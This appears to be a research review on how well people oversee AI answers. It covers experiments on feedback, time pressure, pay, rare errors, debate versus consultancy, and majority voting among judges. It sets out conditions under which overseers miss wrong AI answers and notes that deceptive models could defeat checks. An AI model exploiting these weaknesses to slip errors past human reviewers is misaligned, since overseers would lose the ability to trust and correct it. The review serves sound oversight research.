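The same person may catch a mistake on a quiet morning and miss it at the end of a long shift. An employer can change working conditions more easily than a person's intelligence or trust in AI, so it matters which has the larger effect. The most studied conditions are whether people find out when the AI was wrong, how much time they have, whether they are rewarded for accuracy, and how often the AI makes mistakes.

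### Feedback and an adviser's track record

Jones and colleagues designed their four experiments to test whether people learn to distrust an adviser that is repeatedly wrong. Each participant had five conversations. In the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

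The table shows how often AI advisers persuaded people in the fifth conversation. The first two experiments used a question the participant had been unsure of. The third used the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong.

| Final question | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
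| Experiment 1: person unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: person unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: person sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: person sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Experiment 4: person sure, right half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

People who got feedback relied much more on advisers with a good record. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The third experiment is the best evidence because it assigned feedback at random, while the first two ran at different times. In both comparisons, feedback made a consistently wrong adviser 27 or 28 points less persuasive.

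But feedback also made a reliable adviser's first mistake more likely to mislead people. In the third experiment, 67% of people who received feedback gave up a correct answer because an adviser that had been right all four times before argued against it, compared with 38% without feedback. It is reasonable to trust an adviser with that record, but that trust can lead people to accept a wrong answer.

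People without feedback did notice some errors. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, advisers who disagreed with them persuaded them 81% of the time when arguing for the truth and 48% of the time when arguing for a falsehood. Yet people who had heard four false arguments were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

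The researchers also conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained, but in their fourth experiment people seemed to gain it too. AI advisers won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, compared with 50% for human advisers, and a perfect record raised the AI's figure only to 90%. However, the AI's starting point looks high because most of those first arguments were true. Among people whose adviser was right half the time, the AI started at 74%. From that starting point, a perfect record raised persuasion by 16 points and a mixed one lowered it by 19.

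These effects are much larger than those of the personality traits in the same experiments. One standard deviation of need for cognition made a difference of 3.9 points, and feedback about a consistently wrong adviser made about seven times that difference. The form of the advice also mattered. In the third experiment, conversations persuaded 42% of people, while a one-line hint naming the answer persuaded 17%. But an adviser that is wrong four times in a row is an extreme case, and people would learn much less from feedback about a system that makes occasional mistakes.

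### Why the truth helped only people who were already sure

Without feedback, people can't reliably tell whether an argument is true from how convincing it is. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 disagreements in which the adviser's track record didn't indicate whether it was right this time. AI advisers won 81% of these disagreements when they were right and 71% when they were wrong.

Almost all of that advantage came from people who started out confident. For people who were 50% sure of their original answer, the AI was about 1 percentage point more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. For people who were 90% sure, the difference was about 17 points. The estimated persuasion rates correspond to a d' of about 0.04 for the first group and 0.49 for the second.

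A likely reason is that people who are confidently right know something that a false argument has to contradict. One question asked when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The answer is day 9, but some advisers had to argue for day 5. Someone who understands doubling can point out that the jar would then be full on day 6, while someone who is guessing can't test the answer this way. AI advisers assigned the false answer to this question backed down in 54% of conversations.

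The advantage also seems to depend on having an argument to test. When people in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint, without feedback, they were no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one.

Some of the advantage came from advisers that gave up. Without those conversations, the gap between true and false arguments shrinks from 10 points to 8 and narrowly misses statistical significance, but it depends slightly more on confidence. A more serious limitation for oversight is that participants were at least 90% sure of only 21% of their original answers, and people tend to consult chatbots about things they don't know.

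### Time pressure

Shaw and Nave expected people in a hurry to rely more on a chatbot. In their second study, 228 participants had 30 seconds for each CRT question and 257 had no time limit. As in their first study, the chatbot gave a right or wrong answer at random.

Time pressure made people answer less accurately. On a question without the chatbot, 33% of people with a time limit were right, compared with 47% of those without one. When the chatbot was available, the figures were 39% and 52%. But people with a time limit opened the chat slightly less often, on 50% of questions compared with 54% for those with unlimited time.

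The next table shows how often people followed the chatbot once they had opened it, in this study and the next.

| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

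People with a time limit followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice, but the drop in d' could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The drop may also partly reflect how the test works, since people who typed the first answer that came to mind would count as following the wrong advice.

Shaw and Nave later pooled their experiments and estimated that time pressure tripled the odds of following a wrong answer rather than correcting it. The plausible range runs from almost no effect to a tenfold increase. The comparison leaves out people who rejected the wrong answer without finding the right one, and this group grew under time pressure. Time pressure therefore made people worse at finding correct answers, but it is uncertain whether it made them more willing to accept wrong ones.

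When the chatbot was right, it helped offset the time pressure. People who used it at least twice under the time limit correctly answered 71% of the questions it got right and 12% of those it got wrong.

### Pay and feedback together

In Shaw and Nave's third study, 450 people worked without a time limit. About half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. The others got neither pay for accuracy nor feedback.

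Among people who opened the chat, pay and feedback raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20.0% to 42.3%, though people still followed more than half of it. Acceptance of right advice also rose, from 87.6% to 92.2%. People became better at telling right advice from wrong (d' rose from about 0.31 to about 1.22), while their overall tendency to accept advice (c) changed much less.

The design can't show whether the pay or the feedback was responsible, because everyone who got one also got the other. Feedback could have shown people that the chatbot was worth checking, though not which answers to distrust, since the chatbot's errors were random. Pay could have made them willing to check. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, pay without feedback helped only a little, but people can't work out which car a film character drives by thinking harder. An experiment with four groups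 (pay, feedback, both and neither) would separate the two effects.

Much of the improvement probably came from people solving more of the puzzles themselves. On a question they answered without the chatbot, 64% of those given pay and feedback were right, compared with 42% of the others. Pay and feedback might help much less when an overseer cannot work out the answer.

The situation mattered about as much as the person in the pooled analysis of people who either followed a wrong answer or corrected it. Pay and feedback multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by 0.38, and a one standard deviation increase in fluid intelligence multiplied them by 0.37. Two people chosen at random differ in fluid intelligence by slightly more than one standard deviation on average, so replacing one participant with another could matter as much as adding pay and feedback. Trust in AI had a larger effect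 than either.

### When errors are rare

In experiments on wrong advice, the AI errs far more often than a useful tool should. Its errors range from two of 12 skin photographs in Xu and colleagues' study to almost every question in the film experiments. Many everyday systems make fewer mistakes on routine tasks, and a lower error rate changes how much checking is worthwhile and how well people do it.

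When errors are rare, accepting almost everything can be the best policy. If all mistakes are equally costly, signal detection theory gives the threshold that produces the most correct verdicts:

best c = ln(share of wrong answers ÷ share of right answers) ÷ d'

For a judge with a d' of 1, the best c is 0 if half of the answers are wrong, and the judge then accepts 31% of the wrong ones. If only 5% are wrong, the best c is about −2.9, and the judge accepts more than 99% of the wrong ones. Most answers that look suspicious to this judge are right, so rejecting them does more harm than good. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, and 5% of answers are still wrong, the best c is about −0.6, and the judge should accept only 56% of the wrong ones.

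Checking also takes time. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check of a company's financial statement takes 27 minutes, and a missed error leads to ten hours of lost time. A full check therefore saves time only if more than 4.5% of statements contain an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes). The paper tested an AI reviewer, not people, and the reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common.

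People also miss rare errors for reasons other than sensibly saving effort. Psychologists have found a low-prevalence effect, in which people looking for something, such as a weapon in X-rayed luggage, are more likely to miss it when it seldom appears. Making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

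Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d') did not clearly change. For someone checking AI output, the target is an error, so the equivalent would be accepting answers more readily when errors are rare. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest effects. The analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professional searchers such as radiologists and airport screeners.

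The effect also appears when people judge one item at a time, as overseers often do. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and the students knew it, they missed 51% of the cancerous ones.

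Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was nearly one standard deviation larger when people got feedback after every decision. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. The participants who accepted a mistake from a previously perfect adviser may have learned to expect no mistakes in the same way. Feedback seems to make people wary of a system that often fails, but less watchful with one that rarely does.

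A field experiment by Epping and colleagues supports this explanation. The 290 participants classified images of cells, 20% of which were cancerous, and received feedback on a third of the images. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms than when only 20% did. They apparently judged how common cancer was from the images with feedback.

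Boredom may matter as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets that appeared on 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. Mind wandering is hard to distinguish from a higher threshold for reporting a target, because someone who answers "nothing there" without looking properly will also catch fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms.

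Researchers have had little success in reducing the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier project that tried seven changes, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, higher rewards for rare targets helped people find them, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Pay might therefore help overseers less when errors are rare than it did when half of the answers were wrong.

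It is still uncertain whether these findings apply to AI answers. Caruso and colleagues note that rarity can have the opposite effect when people sort ambiguous items into categories without feedback, because people start to include doubtful examples as clear ones become rare. An overseer who seldom sees a serious error might similarly begin to reject answers for trivial faults. The students who classified cells didn't show this effect, but they knew how rare the cancerous ones were.

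Two studies of AI output come close to testing the question. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five wrong. Participants then bid to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If the tool kept succeeding at the same rates, using it would be worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so people responded to the error rate, but less than it seemed to justify. The study did not measure whether participants could spot errors.

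The other study, *EduPanel* (2026), did measure that. Experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and about a quarter of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d' of about 1.13 and a c of about −0.72. Large errors were easier to catch than small ones. But the share of errors stayed the same, so the study doesn't show what would happen if errors were rare. If rarity lowered c by another 0.5, for example, experts with the same d' would catch 26%.

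The evidence lacks an experiment that gives people equally fluent AI answers at several error rates, say 2%, 10% and 50%, and counts the errors they catch.

### Does the situation change who falls for wrong answers, or only how many people do?

If haste or feedback affects everyone about equally, the same people will remain the most susceptible whatever the conditions. If it affects some people more than others, a person who does well in a calm test might do badly in a busy office.

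Shaw and Nave found no sign that time pressure changed who followed the chatbot. The links with trust, need for cognition and fluid intelligence did not differ significantly between people with and without a time limit. The estimate for trust is precise enough to suggest that at least about half of the link would remain under time pressure. The comparison is less informative for the other two traits, which had no clear link with following the chatbot in that study.

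The study compared the effects of pay and feedback on people who used the chatbot often and people who rarely did. Both groups improved, and neither showed a significant change in how much the chatbot's accuracy affected them. But the estimates are so uncertain that frequent users could have benefited much more than the others, or less.

The results from Jones and colleagues also suggest that conditions change how many people follow bad advice more than they change which people do. The link between scores on their susceptibility questionnaire and persuasion was similar in size in all three experiments that used it, with or without feedback. The separate estimates are imprecise, though, and detecting a difference between two effects takes far more participants than detecting either effect alone.

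Even a trait with the same odds ratio in every situation will seem more important in some than in others. An odds ratio of 0.85, about the size of the link with need for cognition, would lower an 89% persuasion rate only to 87%, but would lower a 48% rate to 44%. Personality will therefore seem to matter less in an experiment where nearly everyone follows the AI.

Who resists a wrong answer depends partly on what each person knows about the particular question. Someone who understands doubling may reject a false argument about how sourdough grows, then a minute later accept one about whether the water level in a pool rises or falls when someone in a canoe drops a rock overboard. Another participant might do the reverse.

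## How well do non-experts judge AI answers in oversight experiments?

What people already know about a question may also explain an encouraging early result in scalable oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with an unreliable language model while answering hard multiple-choice questions. They did better than the model alone and much better than they had on their own.

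The experiment was based on a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help. They are in the same position everyone would be in with a system that knew more than any expert, except that experts can check the results at the end.

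Bowman and colleagues used existing answer keys instead of experts. One task used exam questions, many on specialized subjects. The other used questions about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left no time to read the whole story. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it.

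Those results come from very few people. Five participants each answered 100 questions per task, and the researchers excluded one of them from each analysis. On the exam questions, the excluded participant got 84% right without help, compared with 57% for the other four. On the stories, the figures were 89% and 49%. Both excluded participants outperformed the model. Excluding them makes sense in a study of people who know less than the model, but it also removes the largest difference between participants that the experiment found.

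### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from that experiment. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best on questions where they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. These results don't support the suggestion by Bowman's team that people did well partly because they cross-examined the model.

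The researchers suggest that people may have used a simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 70% of the time both on those questions and on the others. The person gets the first 30% right and 70% of the rest, or 79% in total. That is nine percentage points better than the model, even though the person caught no errors on questions they couldn't have answered alone.

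This advantage shrinks as models improve. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same person gets 96.5% right, a gain of only 1.5 points. If the model correctly answers every question the person could answer alone, the gain disappears, and the person accepts all of the model's errors.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People probably send more messages about harder questions and also get more of those questions wrong, which would produce the same pattern even if cross-examination helped. The explanation also doesn't fit the story task, where the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. People who hadn't read a story had little knowledge of their own, yet they still beat the model. They may have contributed something else, such as skill at finding and interpreting the relevant passage.

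### Chatting with a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested what people can do without relevant knowledge by giving 192 people online four two-choice questions each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. When the researchers had asked it beforehand, it had answered three of each person's four questions correctly.

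Participants got 55% of the questions right before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards. They would have got 75% right if they had accepted its original answers.

The reported counts also show how well people told right answers from wrong ones. When the model's original answer was wrong, people got 72 of 192 questions right, or about 38%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that they got about 82% right when the model was correct. If undecided answers count as errors, people accepted about 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, for a d' of about 0.60 and a c of about −0.62. Shaw and Nave's participants had almost the same d' on much simpler puzzles.

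Even the 38% overstates how many errors people caught. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation, so the participant had nothing to catch. In another 12, participants seem to have chosen an answer by mistake or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about one in five of the model's original errors, people drew contradictions out of the model, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

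Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a clear improvement, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Reading both arguments also made people move less towards the model's answer, with no clear difference between its right and wrong answers, which suggests they were more reluctant to accept anything it said. That reluctance alone should have made them miss some right answers. The researchers saw no sign of this, so participants may also have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

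### What reasoning tests predicted

Participants then took four tests. The 2025 preprint of *Confirmation bias* reports the test results, but the shorter version published in March 2026 leaves them out and calls the whole experiment preliminary. Both versions give the same accuracy figures.

Accuracy on the main task correlated at 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with syllogistic reasoning, the ability to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. It did not correlate significantly with scores on a difficult grid puzzle or on CRT-2, a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test that relies less on arithmetic and more on trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after passing the person in second. Numeracy, syllogism and CRT-2 scores did not predict the main outcomes, such as accuracy or how far people moved towards the model's answer, when the researchers added them to their regressions.

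These results are weak evidence that the traits don't matter, because four questions are too few to measure how well someone judges answers. Luck on a four-question test has a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. If people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as only about 0.20. The weak correlation with numeracy could therefore reflect a much stronger link, or be partly due to chance.

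The test scores also can't show who resists wrong answers. Each participant saw only one question that the model had originally got wrong, so accuracy depended mostly on accepting its right answers, and a gullible person could score well.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

The second experiment in *Confirmation bias* was much more demanding. Its 106 participants were freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already completed a small version of the task. Over several weeks, each answered 48 questions on similar subjects, for $17.50 per question. For each question, they gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and participants again knew that it was right most of the time. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check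 its answer.

After roughly 1,700 hours of research in total, the freelancers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers. The list may not have helped because its suggestions were poor. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

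Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But some increase in confidence would have been reasonable. If people's research reveals 40% of wrong answers and never leads them to doubt right ones, the answers they still accept are right 83% of the time, up from 75%. They should then be more confident in all of those answers, including the wrong ones. If their research reveals only 10%, the figure rises only to 77%. The freelancers ended up no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer, which suggests that their research revealed few errors and justified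 only a small increase in confidence.

The last 39 participants still scored 74% or 75%, even though they could earn an extra $15 for almost every question they got right. Pay and feedback had helped Shaw and Nave's participants, but those participants could work out the answers to their puzzles, while the freelancers had to learn some surgery or contract law in 20 minutes.

Ten other people answered the same questions by researching online, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of those 106.

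One explanation is that GPT-4's answers raised the scores of the weakest researchers and lowered those of the strongest. If everyone had accepted every answer, they would all have scored 75%, regardless of ability. This comparison is suggestive at best, because it involved only ten people and they were not randomly assigned to work without AI.

### Why questions differed more than people

The probability that participants gave to the correct answer varied more between questions than between people. In log-odds, which are 0 at 50% and rise as the probability does, the estimated standard deviation was 0.85 between questions and 0.29 between people.

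These figures are easier to understand as probabilities. After research, the average for the group without the list was equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 79%. That rises to 83% for someone one standard deviation better than average and falls to 74% for someone one standard deviation worse. For a question one standard deviation easier than average, the figure is 90%, and for one that much harder, it is 61%. The question therefore mattered much more than the person answering it, which would limit the benefit of hiring better judges for this task.

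But the estimate for people probably understates how much they differ in susceptibility. It combines questions that GPT-4 got right with those it got wrong. Trusting GPT-4 helps on the first group and hurts on the second, so trusting and sceptical judges can have similar overall results. The estimate also includes answers people gave before they saw GPT-4's, when most were close to guessing and had little room to differ. And the freelancers had already passed a trial task, so the sample may not have included the least careful people.

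Some of the variation between questions must come from whether GPT-4 answered them correctly, because a wrong answer with a plausible explanation makes a question harder for everyone who reads it.

Professional experience in medicine or law had no clear effect either. However, only 16 people in the study reported medical experience and 10 legal experience. The analysis also tested whether experience helped across all 48 questions, so any advantage a lawyer had on contract law would have been diluted by questions about surgery and Lojban.

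This experiment resembles real oversight more than most do, because the judges knew what the system had answered, knew it was usually right, and could look things up. But a real overseer might have more than 20 minutes for an important question, and would seldom know that exactly one of two answers was correct.

### Debating a story the judge can't read

Unlike the freelancers, a judge in a debate hears from an opponent who has a reason to point out errors. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Two debaters read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the story, but saw the arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could also ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

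The 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges were right 84% of the time with two debaters and 74% with a single human consultant, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. Debates were also about a third shorter than consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right about equally often with debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving for debate to make a difference.

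The judges varied in accuracy. The two most accurate got all 36 of their human debates right, although the best records in any group partly reflect luck. Some mistakes came from habits that training might change. In a third of the debates they got wrong, judges had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so the debaters could not respond to their final reasoning.

These conditions favoured debate. Judges learned the correct answer after each session, and many were experienced debaters themselves. The marked quotations gave them reliable evidence, whereas an overseer judging a claim about chemistry may have no text that settles it.

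A later experiment by Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on reading comprehension questions of this kind. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that human judges in that experiment reached up to 88% accuracy. Khan's team also found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate because half of those consultants argued for a false answer.

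### Judges who already have a view

Overseers often have opinions about the claims they check, whereas hardly anyone has an opinion about an obscure science fiction story. Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. These participants judged claims such as whether homemade masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o, working from reference sources, acted either as two debaters or as a single consultant who was right about half the time. Judges could ask questions over three rounds. The debate and consultant setups each had 448 sessions.

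Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Sceptics and people with mainstream beliefs both gained about seven percentage points from debate. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 63% to 56% among people with mainstream beliefs but rose from 59% to 64% among sceptics.

The difference in accuracy under consultancy came mainly from sessions where people started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. People with mainstream beliefs gave up the right answer in 61% of those sessions, compared with 39% for sceptics. When people started out wrong and the consultant was right, the two groups changed their minds about equally often (78% and 72%), so the sceptics weren't simply harder to persuade. Perhaps people who doubt official advice are used to looking for holes in a confident argument. But each group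 had only 34 people, and the overall difference in accuracy could have been due to chance (p = 0.11 after allowing for repeated judgments by the same person). The study also doesn't show whether a trait such as open-mindedness was responsible.

The next table compares how people responded to a single adviser in three of these experiments. The acceptance rates are calculated from reported results, and those for Michael and colleagues assume that exactly half of the consultants argued for the right answer.

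| Experiment | Adviser right | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confirmation bias*, first experiment | 75% | 82% | 63% | 0.60 | −0.62 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 49% | 84% | 63% | 0.67 | −0.66 |
| Michael and colleagues, human consultants | 50% | 88% | 40% | 1.43 | −0.46 |

The first two groups behaved almost identically, but one scored 71% and the other 60%, almost entirely because of how often the adviser was right. If the consultants in the COVID-19 experiment had been right 75% of the time and the judges had responded in the same way, the judges would have scored about 72%.

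Judges in the story experiment were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They had access to verified quotations, many had debating experience, and they saw the correct answer after every session. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these helped.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

The newest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested debate with a much stronger model and no special access to evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 served as both the debaters and the consultants. The claims were about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. The study's five experiments had 507 human participants in total, and each person judged only one topic.

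Among the 92 people who read a debate and then judged the same claim again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who talked to a consultant, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%.

The improvement from debate is less impressive than it looks, because those judges started below 50% accuracy and would have risen to about 50% just by guessing. Their final score is not clearly better than guessing or than the consultancy group's score. The difference between the groups was about 9 points, with a plausible range from −6 to 24.

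Better evidence for debate comes from who changed their minds. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer (11%) switched away from it. Guessing would have made both groups switch equally often. In consultancy, where people heard from a single adviser, 41% of those who started out wrong switched, and so did 44% of those who started out right. Debate therefore seems to have helped people decide when to change their minds in a way that consultancy did not.

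After a debate, accuracy on specific claims improved most among people who were wrong about the wider topic. Someone who believed that no supersonic aircraft had ever flown, for instance, would probably also be wrong about American policy towards supersonic passenger flights. Accuracy in this group rose from 20% to 44%, compared with a rise from 62% to 70% among people who were right about the wider topic. Most people with the mistaken general belief still got the specific claim wrong after a debate.

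Carro and colleagues also asked another 89 people about a related claim instead of the one in the debate. Their accuracy was 58%, which was not clearly better than guessing, so it is uncertain whether the correction extended to related beliefs. Debate made some weaker AI judges more accurate and others less accurate, though several had started with far more knowledge than the human judges.

Confident judgments were somewhat more reliable. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. Even they were overconfident, and they made up only 28% of the pool. Because each person judged only one claim, the experiment can't show whether some people are consistently better judges.

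The setting resembles oversight in that the judges faced a capable modern model on subjects they knew little about. But the researchers wrote the claims themselves without having experts verify them, and participants couldn't look anything up. Each debater also wrote at most 300 words in total, far less than an overseer might have to read about a complicated proposal.

### Debate compared with simply accepting the answer

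In all these comparisons with debate, the consultant argued for an assigned answer, so judges gained nothing by deferring to it. In practice, an overseer will often know the AI's own answer and know that its answers are usually right.

In open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to defend, which is more realistic than assigning it one. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* worked under a version of this arrangement. When the paper appeared in March 2026, Recchia and colleagues knew of no public experiment in which human judges had done better with any other oversight method than with open consultancy from a leading model. The experiment by Carro and colleagues didn't make that comparison, because its consultants also argued for assigned answers.

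The missing comparison matters more as models improve. A judge who is right 84% of the time after a debate does better than someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 75% of the time, but worse than someone who accepts every answer from one that is right 95% of the time. To be useful with the better system, debate would have to help the judge find the 5% of answers that are wrong without rejecting many of the right ones.

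## What happens when many judges' errors are pooled or used to train a model?

An organisation that can't find one reliable judge might ask several unreliable ones and go with the majority. If eleven judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 92% of the time, because six or more judges seldom go wrong on the same question.

Fluent wrong answers can break that assumption by misleading most judges at once. Suppose instead that four fifths of the questions are ordinary and the rest are misleading, and that each judge is right 80% of the time on the ordinary ones and 30% of the time on the misleading ones. One judge is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). But the majority is right on 99% of the ordinary questions and only 8% of the misleading ones, or about 81% overall. Adding ninety more judges would not help, because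 the majority would then get almost every ordinary question right and almost every misleading one wrong, for a score of 80%.

Voting corrects mistakes that only one person makes but keeps those that most people make. The freelancers in *Confirmation bias* differed much less from each other than the questions did, which suggests that the freelancers shared many mistakes.

A formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into a number of independent judges:

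effective number of judges = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the example with misleading questions, ρ is about 0.19, so the eleven judges provide about as much information as 3.8 independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that ten people labelling short texts (for example, deciding whether one sentence follows from another) were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. That estimate is probably too high, because the study treated the most popular human answer as correct and so could not detect mistakes that most people made.

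Majority voting also exaggerates judges' tendency to accept answers too readily. At the acceptance rates from the first experiment in *Confirmation bias* (82% for right answers and 63% for wrong ones), a majority of eleven independent judges would accept 99% of right answers, but also 82% of wrong ones. Requiring eight approvals instead of six would change these figures to 88% and 37%, much better than a single judge. The stricter rule is less useful when the judges' errors overlap, because a convincing wrong answer can get eight approvals almost as easily as six.

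### Giving confident judges more weight

A simple vote gives a guess the same weight as a confident judgment. AISI proposes research on whether training would improve if developers gave more weight to judgments that raters were confident in. It also lists the option of giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters, whose confidence is a bad guide to how often they are right.

*When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) shows that confidence can help identify the right answer. People working alone judged which of two images contained an odd item and rated their confidence. Koriat later grouped the participants into pairs and, for each trial, took the answer of the more confident member. Those answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair.

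Koriat also reanalysed tasks that included many misleading items, such as pairs of irregular lines where most people misjudged which was longer. On items that most people got right, the more confident answers were right 85.9% of the time, and the better member of each pair of people was right 82.5% of the time. On items that most people got wrong, the more confident answers were right only 19.9% of the time, the better member 26.6%, and the less confident answers 31.9%. At these rates, following the more confident person is more accurate than following the better member only if fewer than about a third of the items are misleading.

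Koriat's explanation is that people with similar backgrounds draw on the same clues. Someone feels confident when most of the clues point to one answer, and other people will probably find that the clues point the same way. Confidence therefore shows how popular an answer is likely to be, which is a sign of truth only when most people are right. For example, someone who is very sure whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia is more likely to be wrong than someone who is less sure. *Subjective Confidence in the Response to Personality Questions* reports that researchers have found this reversal on misleading items in some 20 different tasks. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* derives the same prediction for experts, whose confidence should be a good sign of accuracy only on cases that most of them get right.

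The link between confidence and popularity is stronger for some questions than for others. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* (Koriat and Yehudai, 2026) studied people's feeling that they would recognise an answer they couldn't recall. One person's strong feeling best predicted that others would share it when the question brought a lot of information to mind, correct or not. An AI system's explanation gives every rater the same plausible information, so it may create such shared confidence, although these experiments didn't use AI answers.

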